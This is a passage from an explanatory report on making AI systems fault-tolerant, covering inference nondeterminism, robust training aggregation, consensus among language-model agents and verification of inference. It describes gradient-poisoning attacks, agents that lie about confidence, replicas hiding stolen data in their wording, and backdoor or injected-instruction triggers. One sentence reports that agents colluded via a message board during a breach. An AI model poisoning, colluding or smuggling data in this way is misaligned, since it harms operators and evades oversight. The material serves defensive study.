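Honest components can give different answers because of rounding. A chip keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A server handles several users' requests together in a *batch*, whose size depends on how many people are using the server at the time. The chip divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which can slightly change the model's scores for possible tokens. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can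 make the model pick the other one, and all the later text builds on that choice.

The same batch normally gives the same result every time, so Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that answers differ because parallel processors finish in a random order. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) found an exception. On one type of Nvidia chip with its default software, a prompt running alone produced different texts in repeated runs. At one step a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to change the next token.

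An agent's output can be an action, so a small difference may matter more there than a different word would in an essay. Qi and colleagues report testing a model on 188 requests to call a software function. For two of them, the model produced a different call when only the shape of the batch changed.

### What identical output costs

Thinking Machines rewrote the *kernels*, the small programs that run on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

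Most later measurements show a larger slowdown. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed identical output cut the throughput of a batch of eleven by 56%, because the other ten had to use the slower kernels too. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured losses of up to 74%, and one step of text generation for 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4. Qi and colleagues found that such kernels added 118% to 150% to the total time. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a much smaller slowdown, about 1.8%, but its developers were testing their own system on a single family of chips.

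Another approach has less overhead because it keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes the shape of the batch instead. CoRun processes each prompt by itself, then pads every batch to 256 places with dummy entries while it generates text. This cut the time from 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6, though the dummy entries waste a lot of work when few users are active. BlockLock keeps the batch size constant and pads each prompt to a fixed length. Its overhead was only 5% to 7% in batches of four.

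CoRun and BlockLock guarantee identical output only on the same type of chip running the same software. Replicas that rely on them to vote on exact text must therefore share both, so one defect can affect them all.

The clocks of PBFT's replicas can also differ, so the primary proposes a time for all of them to use. Similarly, one replica of a language model could write the text while the others check each token against their own scores. But the checkers would have to accept any token that scored close to their own top choice, which would give a faulty writer some freedom to steer the text.

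### Agreeing to within a tolerance

If the outputs are numbers, the components can settle for values that are close together. This doesn't reduce the minimum of 3*f* + 1, as the example of the generals' attack time showed, but it allows a simpler method. In 1986, Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, set two conditions:

- The honest components' final values differ by at most a chosen tolerance.
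- Each of these values lies within the range of the honest starting values.

In each round, every component sends its value to all the others. Each then discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest values it received, averages the rest and uses the result in the next round.

Suppose a system has seven components, two of them faulty. The honest ones hold 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12, and the faulty ones send 1,000 and −1,000. The plain mean is 7.4, lower than every honest value. Discarding the two highest and two lowest values leaves 10, 10 and 11, whose mean, the *trimmed mean*, is 10.3.

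The result always stays within the range of the honest values. If a value higher than every honest one survived the trimming, it and the *f* discarded values above it would make *f* + 1 false values, but the faulty components can send only *f*.

Faulty components can also send different values to different recipients. Suppose both send 1,000 to component A and −1,000 to component B. After trimming, A has 10, 11 and 12, while B has 9, 10 and 10, so their averages are 11 and 9.7. These averages are 1.3 apart, whereas the honest values were originally up to 3 apart.

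Dolev and colleagues average only the smallest remaining value and every *f*-th one after it. A would then average 10 and 12 to get 11, and B would average 9 and 10 to get 9.5. The gap is slightly wider in this example, but their rule at least halves the spread of honest values in every round, whatever the faulty components do. With seven components, averaging all three remaining values guarantees only that the spread shrinks by at least a third.

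If the spread halves in every round, nine rounds bring an initial spread of 3 below a tolerance of 0.01. But the components can't identify which values are honest, so they calculate the number of rounds from the full range of values they received. The two false values stretch that range to 2,000, so the components run 18 rounds.

The method also works when messages may be arbitrarily late, because the 1985 impossibility theorem covers only exact agreement. A component can then wait for only *n* − *f* values, so two honest components may miss different honest values as well as receive different false ones. The 1986 algorithm then needs 5*f* + 1 components. Abraham, Amit and Dolev later reduced this to 3*f* + 1, according to *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013).

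### Why lists of numbers are harder

A model's output is often a list of numbers, or *vector*, such as the probabilities of three outcomes. If the components agree on each number separately, the combined result might make no sense. In Vaidya and Garg's example, three honest components hold (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Agreeing on each number separately could produce (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each number lies within the honest range, but the three add up to 1/2, so they aren't valid probabilities.

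To prevent this, the result has to lie in the *convex hull* of the honest vectors, the set of all their weighted averages. For three points in a plane, this is the triangle with those points as its corners. Mendes and Herlihy, and Vaidya and Garg, worked out how many components are needed. If each vector has *d* numbers, exact agreement in a synchronous system requires at least (*d* + 1)*f* + 1 components, and never fewer than the usual 3*f* + 1. Approximate agreement in an asynchronous system requires at least (*d* + 2)*f* + 1.

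Suppose three components hold the corners of a triangle in a plane, and any one may be faulty. If the first is faulty, the result must lie on the side between the other two. The same applies to the second and third, so the result would have to lie on all three sides at once, which is impossible. The same problem can arise with *d* + 1 components in *d* dimensions.

Adding one more component is enough because of Tverberg's theorem, a result in geometry which implies that any (*d* + 1)*f* + 1 points can be divided into *f* + 1 groups whose convex hulls all share a point. The *f* faulty components can supply points to at most *f* of these groups, so at least one group is entirely honest, and the shared point lies in its hull. The components first broadcast their vectors so that they all have the same list, then use a fixed rule to choose a point that lies in the convex hull of the honest vectors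 whichever *f* vectors are false.

For *d* = 10,000 and one faulty component, a synchronous system needs at least 10,002 components and an asynchronous one needs at least 10,003. During training, each vector has one number for every weight in the model, so a model with eight billion weights would need more than eight billion components.

### Weaker goals for vectors

A designer can avoid this requirement by accepting a weaker guarantee, such as keeping each number within the range of the honest values for that number, as in the example with probabilities. The result then lies in a box around the honest vectors, possibly outside their hull, and 3*f* + 1 components are enough however many numbers each vector contains.

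Another option is to get as close as possible to the average of the honest vectors. Cambus and Melnyk (2023), in *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols*, point out that nobody can distinguish a faulty component from an honest one with unusual data. Any *n* − *f* of the vectors might be the honest ones, so the average of each such group is a candidate for the honest average. The best guess is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the candidates. They measure a method's error as a multiple of that ball's radius.

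| Guarantee (synchronous system) | Components needed | Worst-case error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Result lies in the honest convex hull | (*d* + 1)*f* + 1, and at least 3*f* + 1 | At least 2*d* |
| Each number lies within its honest range | 3*f* + 1 | At most 2√*d* |
| Result equals the honest vector if all honest vectors are identical | 4*f* + 1 | At most 3.8 |

For *d* = 10,000, these errors are at least 20,000, at most 200 and at most 3.8, respectively, so the strictest guarantee gives the worst approximation of the average. The method in the last row averages the *n* − *f* vectors that lie closest together, but finding them can take exponential time.

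### Combining gradients from faulty workers

Most research on faults in training assumes a trusted server that collects gradients from the worker machines, combines them and updates the model. Only the server receives the gradients, so equivocation is not a problem and an honest majority can be enough. Without such a server, the workers have to agree on a vector among themselves.

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that a single Byzantine worker can arbitrarily change a plain average of the workers' gradients. If 99 honest gradients add up to *S*, the hundredth worker can make the average equal any *g* by sending 100*g* − *S*.

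Between 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed several replacements for the average:

- The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value for each weight separately.
- The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest values for each weight and averages the rest.
- *Krum*, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced, picks one worker's whole gradient. It gives each gradient a score by adding up the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the gradient with the lowest score.

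With the earlier values of 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 1,000 and −1,000, the median is 10 and the trimmed mean is 10.3. Krum scores each value by adding the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, then selects the value with the lowest score. Here it selects 10, which scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, while 12 scores 1 + 4 + 4 = 9.

### Attacks that look like ordinary variation

All three rules stop absurd values, so an attacker has to send plausible ones. Honest gradients vary because each worker calculates its gradient from a different random sample of data. This lets the attacker send a gradient that differs from the honest ones without standing out.

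Krum measures distance across the whole gradient, so it can miss a large change to one number. Suppose gradients have a million numbers, and honest workers' values for each number vary with a standard deviation of 0.001. Two honest gradients are then typically about 1.41 apart. A faulty worker sends the honest average but changes one number by 0.9. Its gradient is about 1.35 from each honest one, so Krum picks it, even though the changed number is off by 900 standard deviations. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault described this weakness in 2018.

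Coordinate-wise rules prevent such large changes but allow small ones to every number. If both faulty workers in the earlier example send 9, the trimmed mean falls to 9.7, below the honest average of 10.4. The server has no reason to reject their values, because an honest worker also sent 9. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed in 2019 that such shifts can defeat all three rules. Honest variation tends to cancel out over many training steps, but the attacker can push in the same direction at every step.

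One remedy is *momentum*, in which each worker sends a running average of its own recent gradients. Averaging 100 independent gradients reduces the random variation by a factor of ten, so an attacker can deviate much less without standing out from the honest workers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) analyses robust training with and without momentum.

### When honest workers have different data

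Momentum doesn't help when honest workers differ because they have different data. Suppose ten phones are learning a single number, and one of them may be faulty. Nine have data that point to 0, and the tenth reports 10. The best answer is the average of all ten, 1, if the tenth phone is honest, and 0 if it is faulty. The server receives the same reports either way, so any rule must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of these cases. Longer training doesn't help, because the phones will keep reporting the same values.

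In this example the minimum error is *f*/*n* times half the distance between the two kinds of data. If three of the ten phones report 10 and all three may be faulty, the possible answers are 3 and 0, and the minimum error rises to 1.5. The trimmed mean would return 0 in both examples because it discards every report of 10, even if the phones that sent them are honest.

According to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, early analyses typically avoided this problem by assuming that every worker's data came from the same source. Researchers now treat differences in data as the normal case and study how much error they cause when combined with random variation. They have also moved from separate proofs for each rule to general conditions that many rules satisfy. The resulting error bound in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* depends on the share of faulty workers and on how much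 the honest ones differ.

Giving several workers the same data can reduce the error, because their gradients then differ less. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026) tests a method of this kind, which trained models better than the same robust rules did without the repeated work. The method's advantage grew as the data became more varied, but this approach requires extra computation and data sharing between workers.

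A company that trains a model in its own data centre can usually reduce or remove the differences between honest workers. It can shuffle the data so that all workers draw from the same mixture, or have several workers repeat the same calculation and compare the results. If the kernels are deterministic, any difference between the repeated results reveals a fault, and an ordinary majority vote works again. Hospitals or phone users who keep their data private can't use either method, so honest participants will still give different answers.

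El Mahdi El Mhamdi, one of Krum's inventors, argued in 2019 that this research also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. According to the notes for the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *The Byzantine Generals' Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning*, he regards misinformation and the poisoning of public debate on social media as problems of resilience to poisoned data. For example, a system that recommends videos learns from both real users and fake accounts. Real users want very different things, so the unavoidable error may be large. A rule that discards unusual behaviour would ignore honest minorities along with the fake accounts.

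## Do language-model agents reach agreement among themselves?

Engineers can get language-model agents to agree in two ways. The agents can negotiate, reading one another's messages and deciding for themselves when they agree. Or each agent can produce only an answer or a score, while ordinary software runs the agreement protocol. The 3*f* + 1 bound guarantees little about the first design, because it shows that a correct program exists for that many components, and a prompted language model may not behave like that program.

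### Negotiating a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of agents play a simple game. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent has a reason to prefer any of them. In every round, each agent sends everyone a proposal with a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, and it fails if that hasn't happened after 50 rounds.

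Even with no adversaries, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate was lower in larger groups, falling from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. All the agents see the same proposals, so a one-line program that had each agent take the smallest would succeed every time.

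Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four adversaries to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one adversary made the success rate collapse. The groups mostly ran out of rounds without agreeing and rarely settled on a wrong number, so the adversaries damaged liveness much more than safety. The stopping rule made stalling easier, because if three or four adversaries vote to continue, the game can end only when all eight honest agents vote to stop in the same round.

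These adversaries were fairly weak. They had to send the same message to everyone, and the experiment covered only one adversarial strategy. Since all agents saw the same proposals, the honest ones could have reached a common number in one round by taking the median. No rule could guarantee that this number came from an honest agent, but most groups never reached a common number at all.

Warning Qwen3-14B agents that adversaries might be present also lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% when there were none.

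*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) reports a similar effect in a game for four agents running different models. Each agent earns 10 points if all four cooperate, 3 if it plays safe, and nothing if it cooperates while another agent doesn't. Each agent announces one word before choosing. When agents could see only two neighbours' announcements and the prompt told them so, all four cooperated in 5% of rounds. When the prompt didn't mention this limit, all four cooperated in every round.

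El Mir and colleagues suggest that the agents became suspicious of players they couldn't see. But the second prompt also left out the number of players. The same change in wording raised cooperation from 70% to 100% when everyone could see every announcement, so hidden messages don't explain the whole effect.

### Do stronger models do better?

Language-model agents do reach agreement when there are no adversaries among them. On the consensus task in *AgentsNet* (2025), which gives partial credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Gemini 2.5 models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout scored just under 0.7.

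*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) tested a harder task, in which thirty-six agents had to all choose the same colour, red or blue, while seeing only their neighbours' choices. Half preferred red and half preferred blue. Each agent earned £0.20 if the group agreed on the agent's preferred colour, £0.15 if it agreed on the other, and nothing if the group didn't agree. Six open models reached agreement in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%), and ChatGPT 5.6-sol did so in 129 of 180 (72%). People playing similar games have succeeded between 18% and 95% of the time, depending on the conditions.

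ChatGPT gave up its preferred colour more readily and followed the majority of its neighbours more consistently. It still failed in all 30 games in which the agents formed nine tight groups of four and couldn't send messages. In the other conditions it succeeded 86% of the time.

Following the majority can also fail in very large groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that a language model adopts the leading opinion with probability ½(1 + tanh(β*m*)), where *m* is that opinion's lead over the other as a share of the group, and β measures how strongly the model follows majorities. The expected lead after one update is tanh(β*m*), or about β*m* when the lead is small, so a small lead grows only if β is above 1. For GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, β falls as the group grows and is estimated to reach 1 at about 900 and 1,600 agents, respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 and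 GLM-5.2 counted the majority perfectly, which implies no limit on group size.

None of these tests included an agent that lied. An agent that readily follows its neighbours may also be easier to mislead if several of them are corrupt. Even honest groups can agree on something false, as *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found for some models with up to 9 billion weights. Agents may also agree on something their operators don't want. Jones and colleagues included ChatGPT 5.6-sol because OpenAI's agents had used a public message board to collude during the breach of the AI company Hugging Face.

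### Filtering proposals before the agent sees them

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, repeated the number game with 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. They removed the option of voting to stop and counted a run as successful if all the honest agents held the same number at the end. In one set of ten runs per setting, seven runs succeeded with no adversaries, one with two adversaries, and three with four. In theory, 17 agents can tolerate five faults, so a suitable algorithm could solve the task the agents were failing. Giving them more rounds didn't reliably help.

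The researchers then put a few lines of ordinary code between the agents. If there are *B* adversaries, the code removes the *B* highest and *B* lowest proposals before an honest agent sees them, as in the 1986 algorithm for approximate agreement. Nearly every run then succeeded. Even with no adversaries, removing six proposals from each end raised the success rate from six runs in ten to ten in ten, probably because the remaining proposals were closer together and the agents could converge more easily.

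The filter kept working even when adversaries made up a third or more of the group. Anand and Pappas explain that their adversaries pushed towards 0 or 50, which the filter removes. Adversaries who proposed numbers within the honest range might get past it.

### Can six of seven agents be malicious?

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report much greater tolerance of malicious agents. In their method, each agent has a confidence score between 0 and 1 and adopts the answer of any neighbour with a higher score. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. The agents can state their own confidence, or a trained classifier can estimate it from the model's internal activations. With the classifier, groups of seven agents, six of them malicious, chose the right answer to every question in every network tested.

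Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, picking ones that a stronger model usually answers correctly and a weaker one often gets wrong. The "malicious" agents were the weaker model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside an honest GPT-4o mini, and were prompted to solve the problem, not to lie.

In an initial test on mathematics questions, with every agent connected to every other, 63% of the agents' first answers were correct, an average of 4.4 out of seven. At most one of these came from the honest agent, so on average at least 3.4 of the six malicious agents had the right answer before the agents exchanged any messages.

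The result doesn't contradict the one-third bound, which applies to getting several honest components to decide the same value despite the worst possible faults. With only one honest agent, this is trivial because it can ignore the others and keep its own answer. The experiment instead tests whether a group can pick out a correct answer. When an answer can be checked, as in the earlier example of factoring a large number, one good agent may be enough.

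The method also depends on agents reporting their confidence truthfully. A real attacker who controls an agent can make it report any confidence score and can also falsify any report of its internal activations.

### Letting the receiver judge

Lee, Yun and colleagues tested this weakness in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026). They used four strong agents, two weaker honest ones and one adversary that gave poor answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On 30 common-sense questions, with all seven agents connected, average accuracy under the confidence-based method fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. The accuracy of the strong agents, which ran GPT-5, fell from 85% to 17%. In a sparser network, the average fell only to 37.1%, because fewer agents received the adversary's answers directly.

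Their alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what senders claim about their own answers. Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. It then repeats these steps for *T* rounds:

1. It exchanges answers with its neighbours and scores theirs itself.
2. It looks at the answers that score below its own and discards up to *F* of the lowest.
3. It asks its model for an improved answer, based on its current answer and the ones it kept, with their scores.

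Suppose *F* is 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8. If its neighbours' answers score 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, it discards the lowest three. It keeps the 0.7, although it is below 0.8, because it may discard only three.

The network must have enough connections to survive this filtering. For any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group must contain an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. That agent still hears from an outsider after discarding *F* answers, so filtering can't cut both groups off from the rest of the network.

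Seven fully connected agents meet this condition for *F* = 3, which is more than a third of them. But the guarantee is weaker than Byzantine agreement. If a reliable agent has at most *F* faulty neighbours, every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the worst answer from any reliable agent. The scores are the agent's own judgements, so this doesn't ensure that the agents agree or are right.

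The table shows the strong agents' accuracy before and after they communicated in a fully connected network. The first three tests had one adversary and two weaker honest agents, and the last had three adversaries.

| Test | Strong model | Confidence-based method | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| Mathematics (MATH, level 4) | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
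| AIME 2025 competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 competition | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The new method prevents the collapse, but in all four tests the strong agents would have done slightly better without communicating. The method can help weaker models. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 42% to 55% and Qwen3-4B from 68% to 72%.

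With *n* agents and *T* rounds, the method takes *n*(1 + 2*T*) model calls, because each agent answers once and then makes one call to score and one to revise in every round. Seven agents and six rounds need 91 calls, compared with seven for a single vote. An agent scores all its neighbours' answers in one call, so extra connections lengthen the prompts without adding calls.

The new method ignores confidence, so the adversary's false confidence had no effect on it, and these tests don't show how it performs against an attack designed for it. An attacker could write wrong answers that sound convincing enough to earn high scores. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them. They tested groups of only seven or nine agents.

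### Leaving agreement to a protocol

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a system that separates judgement from agreement. Worker agents answer a question independently. Evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as logical consistency. Reliable broadcast gives all honest evaluators the same answers and the same lists of scores. Ordinary code then combines each answer's score lists into their *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and picks the answer with the highest result. Every honest evaluator runs this calculation on the same data, so they all choose the same answer even if their own scores differ.

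The design assumes a known limit on message delay, digital signatures, and an honest majority among both workers and evaluators. On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, it chose 71 correct answers, compared with 64 and 50 for two methods in which agents vote on a leader's proposal. However, Jo and Park assumed that the leader in those two methods would propose a middling answer that could just win enough votes, rather than running the methods in full. Their design took about 221 seconds to reach a decision however many agents were faulty, whereas each successive faulty leader would further delay the other methods.

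In a test on one question with eight honest evaluators, the system withstood six dishonest ones but chose the dishonest worker's answer when there were seven. The honest evaluators were still a majority, but they disagreed among themselves. This matters because if seven evaluators give an answer zero and eight score it honestly, the median is the lowest honest score. The honest evaluators also made mistakes. One wrong answer received a combined score of 83 out of 100, and a correct one received 56. The dishonest workers were easy to spot because they inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random.

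Language models can also help design the protocol. Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026), in *The End of Consensus Research?*, built a system in which an AI agent designed and implemented a new replication protocol and produced a machine-checked safety proof for a model of it. This took about 24 hours and cost an estimated $199 in model use. The protocol tolerates crashes but not replicas that send false messages, and the researchers say human experts are still essential.

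### A proposal to base AI safety on consensus

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running 3*f* + 1 different AI modules on the same input and acting only on what a protocol such as PBFT approves. They give the example of the Space Shuttle, which had four computers running the same software and a fifth with independently written software as a backup. They report no experiments, and the proposal depends on three assumptions that they don't test.

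The modules must produce outputs that software can compare. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing the outputs to a short list of actions, such as "brake" or "continue". This is feasible for a car but much harder for an essay or a long plan. PBFT also doesn't check whether a proposal is wise, so each module would need its own test for accepting one. With four modules, one of them faulty and silent, all three honest modules must accept the same proposal. If they don't, the system stalls, as the agents did in the number game.

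The modules' faults must also be independent enough that no more than *f* modules fail together. The proposal calls for different designs and training data, but models from different developers often make the same mistakes. One of its examples uses three instances of an AI model to check one another's answers. That is fewer than the four modules its formula requires, and the instances could easily share a flaw.

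Finally, most of the modules must be right. In another example, four of a car's five modules classify an object as a harmless plastic bag and one classifies it as a person, so the car drives on. This is correct only if the fifth module is wrong. When braking unnecessarily is much less harmful than hitting someone, a designer might let one or two modules stop the car, although a faulty module could then stop it for no reason. deVadoss and Artzt discuss this trade-off and acknowledge that modules with the same flawed objective could "consistently agree on a bad decision". They also suggest giving more weight to modules that report greater confidence, but a single lying agent exploited this weakness in Lee and colleagues' test.

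## How much would fault tolerance cost a large AI system?

Fault tolerance would add computation, messages and delay. In most AI systems the added computation would be by far the largest burden, because producing one answer with a large model takes much more work than voting on it. In the simplest design every replica does everything, so tolerating *f* faults takes 3*f* + 1 runs of the model for each answer. Tolerating one fault quadruples the computation, and tolerating three multiplies it by ten.

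### Fewer runs of the model

PBFT's replicas both vote on the order of requests and execute them. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) gave these jobs to separate groups. An agreement group of 3*f* + 1 machines orders the requests and issues a certificate for each one. Any machine can check the certificate, so the execution group doesn't have to vote on the order. The execution group needs only 2*f* + 1 replicas, which always produce at least *f* + 1 correct answers.

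The agreement machines run a small, general-purpose program, so in an AI system they could be ordinary servers, and only the execution replicas would need expensive chips. To tolerate three faults, seven execution replicas need three different models, compared with four for ten replicas.

Every extra copy gives an attacker another place to steal data from, including the model's weights. Yin and colleagues therefore put a layer of machines between the two groups to block any answer that too few replicas support. This filter works best when correct replicas give identical answers. If their answers can vary, a compromised replica can hide stolen data in its choice of answer, and a language model has many possible wordings to choose from.

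In *ZZ and the Art of Practical BFT Execution* (2011), Wood, Singh and colleagues reduced the number of runs further by keeping *f* of the execution replicas inactive. If the *f* + 1 active replicas all give the same answer, at least one of them is working correctly, so the answer is right. If they disagree, the system activates the others, which process the same request, and accepts the answer that *f* + 1 replicas share. In a prototype with four web applications, this raised throughput by up to 33% compared with running all 2*f* + 1.

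The table gives the number of runs per request when nothing fails.

| Faults tolerated | Every replica votes and executes | Separate execution group | Spares asleep |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 31 | 21 | 11 |

Language models make sleeping spares harder to use. Without deterministic inference, honest copies of one model would often disagree and wake the spares needlessly. Answers from different models will match only if the answer is a short choice, such as "approve" or "reject".

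A sleeping replica also has to start quickly. Wood and colleagues paused virtual machines in memory, which resumed within milliseconds, but loading a terabyte of model weights at 10 gigabytes a second takes 100 seconds. The best spare is therefore a server that already runs the same model for other users.

### Checking a result without repeating it

Most of a large model's work is matrix multiplication, and a checker can test a product for much less than it costs to compute. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, describe a test that Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose a worker claims that *Y* is the product of *W* and *X*, all of them 10,000 × 10,000 matrices:

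1. The checker picks a random column *r* of 10,000 zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies *X* by *r*, then multiplies *W* by the result.
3. It multiplies *Y* by *r* and compares the two columns.

The ordinary method of computing *WX* takes 10¹² multiplications. The check takes 3 × 10⁸, or about 1/3,000 as many.

If *Y* is wrong, then *Y* − *WX* has a non-zero entry in some column *j*. Whatever the other entries of *r* are, changing its *j*-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so the test can miss the error for at most one of those two values. One test therefore misses a wrong product at most half the time. Twenty tests all miss it less than once in a million times, and together they take 0.6% of the original work.

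When a model writes text for one user, it multiplies *W* by a single column *x* at a time, and the test above would take more computation than repeating the multiplication. The checker can instead pick a secret random row *s* and compute *sW* once. For each claimed result *y*, it then compares *sy* with (*sW*)*x*, which takes 20,000 multiplications instead of 100 million. This works only while *s* stays hidden from the worker.

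The test takes little enough computation for every recipient to run it. If 1,000 components each tested the large product ten times, their combined work would about equal three full multiplications. But each component would need a copy of the matrices, and Lim and Yong point out that a fingerprint of secret weights isn't enough. The test must also allow for rounding, so an attacker can hide small errors within that tolerance.

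### Settling disputes with a referee

In *refereed delegation*, a client gives the same job to several providers, and if their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to machine learning. An earlier version by Canetti and others repeatedly halved the disputed part of the computation, while Verde takes fewer exchanges because it compares many checkpoints at once.

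Suppose two providers disagree about a training run of 8,000 steps. Each sends the referee fingerprints of 20 checkpoints, and the first mismatch narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The providers rerun those steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows it to 20 steps, and then rerun those 20 to find the first disputed step. In total, each provider repeats about 5% of the run. They then compare fingerprints for every operation within that step, and the referee recomputes the first one that differs. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

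The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, so tolerating *f* dishonest providers takes *f* + 1 runs. This is fewer than 2*f* + 1 because everyone trusts the referee. An AI system with no trusted part would need several referees and a vote among them, but each referee would need to check only one operation.

The method also requires honest providers to produce identical results. On one type of chip, Arun and colleagues' software for ensuring this took 98% longer than ordinary software to run a model with eight billion weights, so two such runs take about as much computing time as four ordinary ones. Newer deterministic software is often faster. Their software also kept each run on a single chip, and the largest models don't fit on one. If all the providers make the same mistake, no dispute arises and the client accepts a wrong result.

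### Proofs of inference

A single provider can use a cryptographic proof to show that it ran a model correctly. It publishes a fingerprint of the weights and attaches a proof to each answer. The client can usually check the proof in seconds or less without seeing the weights or trusting the provider.

Producing the proof is the slow part, because it has to cover every intermediate value in the computation and uses a kind of arithmetic for which AI chips weren't designed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports a test on one of the 32 layers of a model with seven billion weights. Proving that the layer had correctly processed a prompt of 2,048 tokens took 47.8 seconds, 249 times as long as running it. All 32 layers would take about 25 minutes. At that rate, one proof takes as much computing time as 249 ordinary runs, so replication takes less for any plausible number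 of faults.

Proofs are getting faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model of the same size. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports 86 tokens a minute for Gemma 3, but for a version with only 270 million weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that the most efficient full prover, FlashProve, takes about 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read the prompt.

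The company Attestable claims a far better result of 53 proved tokens a second on one chip, for a model with 31 billion weights. That would change the comparison with replication, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that outsiders could not rerun the test as of 12 August.

Training is harder to prove than inference. Xia and colleagues needed 253 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step for a model with seven billion weights. This was about 11,000 times as long as the step itself took, even though this type of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model.

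A provider can save computing time by proving only a random sample of the work. Lim and Yong divided a run of a 70-billion-weight model into 163 parts. The provider first commits to the values passed between the parts, so it can't change them after it learns which parts it must prove. It then proves the first part, the last part and three others chosen at random. This took 21 minutes, but the chance of catching a single bad part in the middle was 3 in 161, or 1.9%. The auditor has to supply the random choice, because a provider that could calculate it from its own commitment could keep trying new commitments until the sample missed the bad part. In a test on GPT-2, a much smaller model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

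Sampling suits a client who suspects a provider of running a cheaper model, since that would make most of the computation wrong. It is much less useful against a Byzantine fault, which could turn a refusal into an approval by changing one word. With Song's default settings, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens makes the proof take about 6.6 times the resources, and one changed word could still go undetected.

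### A correct computation can give a bad answer

None of these methods checks whether a judgement is sound. Suppose a poisoned model approves a fraudulent payment because the invoice contains a secret phrase. Two copies of the model will agree, every matrix product will pass Freivalds' test, and the provider can produce a valid proof. The same checks will pass if an unpoisoned model obeys a malicious instruction in the invoice. Song explicitly does not cover whether information from outside tools is true.

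A valid proof may not show that the provider ran a capable model. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider can choose weights that make a large model compute no more than a much smaller one. The proof will still pass verification, because the provider did run the model whose fingerprint it published.

Proofs and referees can therefore replace some of the replicas that guard against bad chips and dishonest providers. But guarding against faults in what a model has learned or read requires independent evidence or different models, and the system has to run those models.

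### Messages and delay

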